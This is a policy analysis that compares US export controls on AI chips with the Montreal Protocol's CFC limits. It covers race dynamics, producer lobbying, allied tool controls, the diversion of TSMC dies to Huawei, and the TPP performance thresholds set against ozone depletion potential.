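Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the claim that chips are the right thing to restrict. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have undermined the controls, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model for much less than its American competitors spent. Amodei had already answered part of this argument in 2025, when he said that the controls were never designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but could still prevent purchases on the scale of a million. The US government has since weakened his reply by approving shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, but the number is close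 to the scale that Amodei thought the controls could prevent.

Chatham House also objects that chips cannot be a permanent chokepoint. Amodei's argument does not require a permanent one, because he grants that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years but says the critical period will come by 2030 at the latest. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) says the central disagreement about the controls is how soon transformative AI will arrive and what chips China will be able to make by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, denying China chips may have done little except give it a reason to build its own industry.

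### The argument that denial speeds up the race

Critics also argue that denying chips to a rival creates the danger it is meant to manage, because a state that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage has reason to hurry, take fewer precautions and cooperate less on safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the advantage Amodei wants and how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and predicts that the race will have no winners.

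*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes the last case, and reports that in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously, rather than when it has fewer chips. On this account, the United States would do better to share evidence about accidents than to restrict chips.

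That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose a laggard values winning at 10, thinks a sprint has a 40 percent chance of success, and puts the expected damage from a catastrophe at 2. Sprinting is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so it sprints. Better evidence of danger could stop it by raising the expected damage to 5. A chip shortage that cut its chance of success to 10 percent would also stop it, since 1 − 2 is negative. But denial can also make winning seem more valuable, by convincing the laggard that the leader would use its advantage against it. If the value of winning rose to 30, the laggard would sprint even with a 10 percent chance of success.

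China's government presents the controls as an abuse of American power. On 17 November 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the latest rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused the United States of overstretching national security to suppress Chinese industry. The Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), said the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders, called for consultation, and threatened countermeasures. In these remarks, neither ministry discussed whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States. Chinese state media also distrust proposals to slow AI development that are paired with denying China chips. Alberto, in *The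 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Global Times describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Defenders of denial reply that the two countries would race anyway. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this would happen by default, and that he understood Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation came to discuss safety. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees with the critics that China will not accept permanent second place, but wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries.

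So far, there is little evidence that denying chips to rivals harms cooperation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicts that the dispute may affect the first official dialogue on AI safety between the two countries. In September 2026, after nearly four years of controls, the two governments still agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, though it is unclear how much they would have agreed on without the controls. Denial may also be slowing China's AI models while speeding up its chipmaking. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese developers are lengthening the time between model releases from six months to a year or more, but also that Huawei has brought forward its next AI chip by nine months.

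### What counts as working

A common limit works if the total falls, or at least grows less than it would have without the limit. For CFCs, the parties could check this by adding up everyone's consumption. Denial works if the gap between the denier and the target is wider than it would otherwise have been, and the total does not matter. Suppose that A starts with 8 units of computing and B with 2, and compare four possible outcomes a few years later:

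| A and B end with | Total (was 10) | A's advantage (was 4 to 1) | Success as a common limit? | Success as denial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 3 | 33 | 10 to 1 | No | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 1 to 1 | Yes | No |
| 30 and 15 | 45 | 2 to 1 | No | No |
| 8 and 1 | 9 | 8 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the first outcome resembles the goal of the American controls. The last would require A to restrain itself too, and B would have little reason to agree to it. The outcome of 5 and 5 is closest to what China might accept, but American officials would see it as a defeat.

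The controls have partly succeeded in denying chips to rivals. Brookings finds that Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, and that Chinese developers are short of computing power because of both the controls and limited capital. It is uncertain how much of the lag comes from the controls, and Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead includes no number to compare the lag with. The controls have failed to limit every producer, but nobody designed them to do that.

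Amodei's argument requires a stricter standard than either of these. The controls must widen the lead, and American developers must use some of that lead to go more slowly than they otherwise would. If China fell from seven months behind to fourteen but American companies kept releasing models at the same pace, the controls would meet Sullivan's standard without improving safety by Amodei's.

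## Few producers, and what they want

The United States can control China's access to AI chips only through the companies that make them. BIS has only a few such firms to instruct, inspect and fine, but they have a lot to gain or lose from the rules and enough money to lobby for the ones they prefer. In the ozone negotiations, the largest producer came to support the limit, whereas the largest designer of AI chips has mostly opposed the controls on sales to China.

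### Concentration in 1986 and now

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in 1986 and about half of those made in the United States, where it had four smaller competitors. The main European producers included ICI in Britain, Hoechst in West Germany and Atochem in France. Reinstein, the American negotiator, recalls in his ADST interview that industrialised countries made almost all CFCs in 1987 and used 90 percent of them. A few governments therefore had authority over nearly every producer.

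The AI chip industry is more concentrated at every stage:

| Product | Largest producer | Approximate share | Main others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (1986) | DuPont | 25% | ICI, Hoechst, Atochem, Allied-Signal |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | Over 60% | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML | Over 90% | Nikon |
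| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over 50% | Samsung, Micron |

The figure for Nvidia is Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of its share of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's share of chips sold on the open market is higher, because Google and Amazon design theirs mostly for their own data centres. The manufacturing and memory shares are based on 2025 sales, and SK Hynix has probably lost some market share to Samsung since then.

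CFCs were easy to make, whereas EUV machines are far harder to copy. India and China were expanding their own CFC production by the late 1980s, and without a treaty there would soon have been more producers.

Concentration also makes lobbying worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs an industry $10 billion. A company with 80 percent of sales loses $8 billion and will spend heavily to change the rule. If a hundred companies share the loss equally, each loses $100 million and can hope the others will pay for the lobbyists.

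### Why DuPont came to support the treaty

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous, but denied that such evidence existed. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely. It also helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that opposed new controls. In September 1986 both the Alliance and DuPont accepted an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont still resisted deep cuts, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify them. On 24 March the company announced it would phase out CFCs entirely.

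DuPont's basic patents on CFCs dated from around 1930 and had expired long before 1986, by which time CFCs were a cheap commodity. This contradicts a popular explanation that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were running out and a ban would push customers towards newly patented substitutes. But DuPont did have a commercial interest in the substitutes, which cost several times as much as CFCs and would find few buyers while CFCs stayed on sale. Reinstein remembers that DuPont was working on alternatives when ICI did not have any yet, and that the talks became partly a trade contest between the two sides' companies. DuPont's lead was not large, though, as ICI opened a plant for HFC-134a, the main replacement refrigerant, in 1990, about as early as DuPont did.

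Others think DuPont feared lawsuits. Asbestos claims had driven Johns Manville, a large American producer, into bankruptcy in 1982, and a company that kept selling CFCs after scientists had tied them to skin cancer could expect similar claims. DuPont also had reason to expect American regulation with or without a treaty, because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA to make it act on CFCs, and EPA had agreed to a timetable. A limit that applied only in the United States would have bound DuPont and left its European competitors free to take its foreign customers.

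The threat of American regulation best explains the change in 1986, because a treaty would bind foreign competitors too. It does not explain why DuPont reversed itself within three weeks in March 1988. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March, between Heckert's letter and the announcement. Nothing about patents or the market for substitutes had changed in those weeks. The new evidence probably persuaded the company's managers, but it also made lawsuits more likely, so we can't tell from the timing whether they acted out of conscience or fear of liability.

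CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so giving them up was also cheap, and the treaty's rules kept producers' costs down. Reinstein explains that companies close a chemical plant that would have to run below about 70 percent of capacity. If two companies each had a plant running at full capacity and the treaty halved their output, both plants would run at 50 percent. The negotiators therefore let producers transfer some of their production allowances, even across borders, so that one plant could close and the other could run near full capacity.

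### Why Nvidia opposes the controls

AI chips bring in about nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia has no substitute to offer Chinese customers, as chemical makers had when HFC-134a replaced CFCs. The closest it came was the H20 and other slower chips, which the U.S. government later restricted too. Export controls can therefore cost Nvidia sales.

Nvidia's potential sales to China are large. Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at around $27,000 each. The orders would be worth about $54 billion, equal to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC to make more, although Beijing had not yet allowed any into China. Nvidia's much smaller licensed sales to China in the autumn of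 2026 suggest that most of these orders never became sales.

Nvidia told Reuters that blocking all American exports had "only benefitted foreign competition". It also said licensed sales to China would not affect its supply to American customers. If that is right, Nvidia has capacity to spare, and each refused order costs it money. If its chips are as scarce as they have mostly been since 2023, the controls cost it little for now. In January 2026, BIS relaxed the H200 rules, moving applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It allowed for a shortage by requiring applicants to certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from American users (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

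Nvidia's longer-term worry is more convincing. Chinese developers who switch to Huawei's chips have to rewrite their software, and they may not switch back. DuPont had a similar problem in 1986, when it faced a limit that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. DuPont could solve the problem by supporting a treaty, but Nvidia cannot do so under the present controls because they target China, where Huawei is based. A limit that also bound Huawei would answer the complaint about competitors, but Nvidia would still lose sales.

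Some of Nvidia's customers disagree with it about export rules. In 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly did too, because both compete for those chips. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill.

Nvidia has often got the policies it wanted, but it is hard to tell how much its lobbying contributed. It campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Other companies and allied governments had also protested, as Morrison Foerster notes.

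### What the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls cover

The American controls of 2022 stopped the main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from supplying China's advanced chip factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron could have taken those sales, so the United States needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports too.

The first Trump administration had already persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to broader restrictions, which they put into rules that don't name China. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, cleaning wafers and depositing thin films. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and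 the wafer to print finer lines.

BIS revised its own list in October 2023, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. BIS also claimed authority over exports of two older ASML immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for both models a year later.

The allied rules are still looser than the American ones in two ways. The American restrictions on supporting China's advanced factories cover maintenance, but Dutch and Japanese engineers have mostly continued to service machines their companies had already sold. Lithography machines need regular calibration and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would reduce the output of factories that already have them. The American rules also require a licence for unlisted tools if the factory receiving them makes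 advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments mostly control tools by type, which leaves more room for sales of older DUV machines. By exposing the same layer several times, factories can use these machines to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows, though this is slower and causes more defects.

BIS has the legal means to override its allies. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to specified foreign-made tools bound for China if they contained any American chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that exporters must presume all chipmaking tools contain one, so the rule affects nearly every such tool in the world. But BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, leaving them to license their own companies' exports.

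Some members of Congress want to use this power. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, asked the State Department to press the Dutch over ASML's reported plan to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). The MATCH Act, introduced the same month, would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

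The American position is awkward because Washington asks the Dutch to give up sales to China while approving Nvidia's. ASML earned about a third of its machine revenue from China in 2025. Chatham House argues that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Europe's CFC producers also lost sales under the Montreal Protocol, but the United States accepted the same cuts.

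South Korea and Taiwan have less choice than the Netherlands and Japan, because the December 2024 exemption does not cover them. Their companies also run factories in China that need American equipment. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to import it until the end of 2025, when BIS replaced that permission with one-year licences. TSMC's Nanjing plant, which makes 16-nanometre and older chips, brought in only about 2.4 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies have also needed their own government's permission to supply Huawei or SMIC, China's largest foundry.

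### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020, after the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to cover them. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. The die reportedly matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

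Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. It designed its own AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, so it would not have been an obvious front company. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* notes that one of Sophgo's reported founders also ran Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines that depended on TSMC and had a lot to lose by deceiving it. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

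Estimates of the number of dies vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million for the scheme and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS added "if true" to its figure. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, cites a higher estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis of 2.9 million dies from about $500 million of wafers. The later teardowns fit with a large stockpile. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C.

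Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, since each uses two. On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's computing speed, so a million would equal about 800,000 H100s. That is nearly half of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's total computing power at the end of 2026. The actual total must be smaller, because some dies fail in packaging and each 910C also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. Even so, one customer's false account of its orders may have given China more computing power than many smuggling operations.

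### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded on 15 January 2025 with a rule for foundries and for the outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) that package chips. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that some designers had misrepresented the performance and intended use of their chips. A foundry can measure a die, but it cannot easily tell how many dies the customer will join together or how much memory the customer will add.

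The rule therefore shifted the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it uses a 16/14-nanometre or finer process and has enough transistors. Under the original version, the foundry could overcome the presumption in two main ways. The first applied if BIS had approved the designer by name or the designer qualified as "authorized", partly because of where it had its headquarters. The second applied if a trusted company packaged the chip and attested that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, so the foundry no longer had to rely on the designer's word.

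The foundry rule referred to the AI Diffusion Rule, so when the government decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether the foundry rule still applied, Alper reported for Reuters. Moolenaar urged BIS to confirm that it did. In summer 2026, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to BIS citing a Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped plans for tighter guidance to chipmakers.

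In November 2026 BIS tightened the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries can no longer use a packager's attestation to clear chips if the designer or its parent company is based in China, another country on BIS's lists of concern, or one of the five newly controlled countries. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized themselves. BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for data-centre chips from designers without either status. A shell company in Malaysia can therefore no longer get its chips cleared by paying a trusted packager, though a front company with approved status could still lie.

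TSMC responded immediately by stopping some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers will have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and no mainland Chinese company is on the approved list.

TSMC has good commercial reasons to be strict. It has plenty of other customers for its advanced processes, and American law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the Sophgo orders, the maximum penalty would be about $1 billion. Like DuPont, TSMC can give up a small part of its business to avoid a large liability.

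Smaller chip designers have more to lose. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has also held back shipments to designers outside China while it checks them, and that the rule affects chips for phones and cars. Israeli designers are in a particularly difficult position because, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they cannot qualify as authorized, so any without approval already face disruption.

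## What is counted: ozone depletion potential and chip performance thresholds

Officials can limit the total amount of a product only if they have a unit to count it in. The Montreal Protocol weights chemicals by their ozone depletion potential (ODP), and BIS rates chips by their total processing performance (TPP). Officials can use either number to add up different products, but ODP measures how much a kilogram of a chemical damages the ozone layer, while TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do.

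### How scientists derive an ODP

Scientists can calculate a substance's ODP by running a computer model of the atmosphere with steady emissions of it, running the model again with the same mass of CFC-11, and dividing the first ozone loss by the second. A simpler formula gives similar answers for long-lived gases:

ODP = (t ÷ t₁₁) × (f ÷ f₁₁) × (m₁₁ ÷ m) × (Cl + 60 × Br) ÷ 3

Here t is the number of years the gas lasts in the atmosphere, f is the share of it that releases its chlorine or bromine in the lower stratosphere, and m is the mass of a molecule. Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in the molecule. A bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms.

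Halon-1301, a gas used to put out fires in aircraft and computer rooms, lasts about 72 years in the atmosphere, compared with 52 for CFC-11. Less of it breaks up (f is about 0.28, compared with 0.47) and its molecules are slightly heavier, but each carries a bromine atom, which accounts for the factor of 20 in the formula. Its ozone depletion potential is 1.38 × 0.60 × 0.92 × 20, or about 15.

The treaty gives halon-1301 an ODP of only 10, because negotiators used the estimates they had in 1987. It gives CFC-12, once a very common refrigerant, an ODP of 1, while recent estimates are nearer 0.75. The parties can revise these values on scientific advice, but they have kept the original ones for CFCs and halons. The errors affected which chemicals countries cut first, but they stopped mattering once the parties agreed to a complete phase-out, because the weighted total must then be zero whatever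 the ODPs are.

### How the treaty uses ODPs

The treaty sets its limits in ODP-tonnes, which are tonnes multiplied by ODP. A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1) and 100 tonnes of halon-1301 (ODP 10) has consumed 1,000 ODP-tonnes of each. But it cannot offset extra halon by cutting CFC-11, because the treaty puts CFCs and halons in separate groups with separate limits.

Within a group, a country can choose what to cut. Halon-1211, used in portable fire extinguishers, has an ODP of 3. Suppose a country's limit for halons is 1,600 ODP-tonnes, enough for 100 tonnes of halon-1301 and 200 tonnes of halon-1211. If it gives up 100 tonnes of halon-1211, it can use 30 more tonnes of halon-1301. This flexibility let governments keep the uses that were hardest to replace. Reinstein recalls in his ADST interview that the Soviet Union very much wanted to keep halons for its military aircraft,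 and that the United States also wanted to protect military uses.

Weighting also rewards partial improvements. HCFC-22, which replaced CFCs in some uses, has an ODP of 0.055 in the treaty, so a tonne of it counts as 55 kilograms. A tonne of a chemical with half the ODP uses half as much of the limit, so manufacturers have no cutoff to aim just below.

### How BIS rates a chip

To count a chip's operations for TPP, the regulations start from its peak rate of multiply-accumulates, the steps in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Each step counts as two operations:

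TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

A chip that does 150 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so TPP is similar at most lengths, and exporters must use the highest value. They must also ignore any speed gained by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with zero-skipping and 1,979 trillion without it, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

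Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced processes (roughly 16 nanometres and finer) counts towards the area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The H20 has the same area but a TPP of 2,368, so its density is 2.9.

The thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists them as follows:

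| Entry on the control list | A chip falls under it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Mondaq explains that BIS added a density threshold to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Without it, Nvidia could have sold four 200-square-millimetre chips, each with a TPP of 4,000, in place of one H100. Each chip would have fallen below a TPP limit of 4,800, but its density of 20 is far above the density limit of 5.92.

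The 2023 rule presumed denial for most Chinese orders of 3A090.a chips. For the weaker 3A090.b chips, exporters had to notify BIS first, and BIS could then require a licence. Only the 4,800 threshold applies to chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards are not controlled.

### Chips designed to fall under the thresholds

Nvidia responded to each version of the rule by slowing down whichever part of the chip BIS was measuring. The figures below are from Nvidia's specifications, with speeds in gigabytes per second.

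| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The October 2022 rule controlled only chips that reached its thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link speed, so Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced. Chinese designers who relied on TSMC did something similar. Biren, a Shanghai company, reportedly lowered the stated link speed of its BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, just under the threshold of 600.

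Slower links turned out to be a weak restriction. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s after writing its own software to make better use of the links. By then, BIS had already brought both the A800 and the H800 under control by replacing its link speed test with a density test in October 2023, as Mondaq notes.

Nvidia then did the opposite with the H20, which has the full link speed of an H100 and faster memory, but about 85 percent less arithmetic speed. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia also planned two smaller chips that fall just below a threshold. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under 1,600. In China, Nvidia replaced its RTX 4090 gaming card, which had a TPP of about 5,300, with a version at about 4,700.

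The density test made avoiding the controls expensive. The H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, but a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. For buyers whose work depends mainly on arithmetic, the rule achieved much of what BIS wanted.

These designs exist because a small difference in performance can decide whether a chip is controlled. A chip with a TPP of 2,399 can fall outside the entry that covers the same chip at 2,400. Under the treaty, by contrast, a 1 percent fall in a chemical's ODP lowers its contribution to the total by 1 percent.

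### What TPP leaves out

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often determines how fast it can run a trained model. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and for each one the chip typically has to read the whole model from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model of 70 billion numbers about 48 times a second. An H20 can do so about 57 times. For one user, each reading requires about 140 billion operations, which either chip does in under a thousandth of a second, so memory speed sets the limit. The H20 therefore generates text about a fifth faster than the H100, though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

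When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the model from memory once to produce a word for each of them, but the arithmetic grows with every user. By this simple estimate, the H20 stays ahead of the H100 up to about 44 users. Beyond that, its slower arithmetic puts it behind, and with hundreds of users the H100 produces several times as many words. The estimate leaves out some complications of real systems, such as the memory each conversation takes up. Training a model and reading a long prompt also depend more on arithmetic, so TPP is a better guide to those tasks.

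The speed of the links between chips matters when a model is too large for one chip, as the largest models are. The chips that share the model have to exchange results for every word, and slow links leave them idle.

American officials eventually took memory bandwidth and link bandwidth into account. Nvidia told investors that the April 2025 licence requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped link speed as a test 18 months earlier.

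BIS used memory bandwidth as a criterion again in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on the H200. BIS (2026) offered case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the applicant met other conditions. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 81 below the limit. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit chips that were already on sale, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had adapted its chips to the thresholds.

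### The 12 million threshold

In November 2026 BIS began to count computing power across many chips. Its licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies applies once those companies have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the closest equivalent in the chip rules to ODP-tonnes.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold (758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656), but only 334 of Nvidia's newer, faster B200s or 223 of its B300s. The H200 counts the same as the H100 because their TPPs are equal, although the H200 reads its memory about 40 percent faster. By the same arithmetic, about 5,070 H20s total 12 million TPP.

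Those H20s probably do not count, though. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in entry 3A090 and the related computers, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The H20 was designed to stay out of that entry. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum of "all of the advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, which also suggests that weaker chips are left out. An earlier BIS licence exception, since withdrawn, added up TPP only for controlled items. BIS could still decide that the separate licence requirement for the H20 makes it an advanced chip. If it does not, a data centre could offer a Chinese company any number of uncontrolled chips without reaching the threshold. The treaty also leaves out chemicals it does not list, but it counts even weak substances once they are listed.

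The threshold also applies to a single data centre, or to several that operate as one, whereas the treaty limits a whole country's consumption. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in total, and stay under the 12 million threshold at every site, provided it was not the main user of any of them.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a national limit. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that it would have given most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP each, equal to about 50,000 H100s. But the United States and 18 allies would have had no cap, and China would have faced a presumption of denial.

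### Capacity is a poor measure of harm

A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone wherever it is released and whoever releases it, but TPP has no fixed relationship with harm. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the computing power it restricts could help foreign governments develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. There is no agreed estimate of how much a unit of TPP adds to any of these dangers. BIS also treats the same chips differently depending on their use, since it exempts data centres that only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

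TPP also measures speed, while ODP-tonnes measure an amount. A chip has the same TPP whether it runs for a day or five years, but it does far more computing in five years. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, 758 of them would take about four years to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) calls the threshold "a very small cluster's worth" and counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training. It estimates that Chinese companies rent such clusters with the combined power of about 1.2 million H100s, nearly 1,600 times the threshold, though it describes its numbers as illustrative. A limit of 12 million TPP is therefore strict for training. It is more relevant to running models, since 758 H100s can serve many users.

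A unit of TPP can also do more work than it used to. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, 12 million TPP in November 2027 will do what would have taken about 34 million a year earlier. By contrast, CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition, and the damage it does depends on atmospheric chemistry rather than technical progress.

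Officials faced this problem with earlier limits on computer exports. In January 2001 President Clinton raised the licensing threshold for countries such as China to 85,000 million theoretical operations a second. President Bush raised it to 190,000 million a year later, as ordinary processors got faster. In 2006 the United States replaced the measure itself with adjusted peak performance (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). TPP may need similar revision, and BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

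Whether an ageing threshold becomes looser or stricter depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to stop someone from building a particular weapon, a fixed threshold gets weaker each year because better algorithms let them build it with fewer chips. If the aim is to keep China behind, the comparison with the best available chip matters more. The 4,800 threshold was about 30 percent of an H100's TPP in 2022 and is about 9 percent of a B300's, so a Chinese buyer limited to chips below it falls further behind as long as BIS leaves it unchanged.

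## Reporting, detection and finding where the chips are

A limit in ODP-tonnes or TPP has little effect unless officials know who holds how much. The parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own quantities, and scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. BIS can learn a lot about chips when they leave the factory, but much less about where they go afterwards.

### Reporting under the treaty

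Article 7 of the Protocol requires every party to report its annual production, imports and exports of each controlled substance to the Ozone Secretariat by 30 September of the following year. Parties list separately the amounts they destroyed, used as feedstock, or traded with states outside the treaty. The Secretariat calculates each party's consumption and compares it with the limit.

Trade figures can be checked against each other. If country A reports sending 500 tonnes to country B, and B reports receiving 300, then one of them has made a mistake or 200 tonnes went somewhere else. This check doesn't work for a factory that sells only at home, because no other government records its sales.

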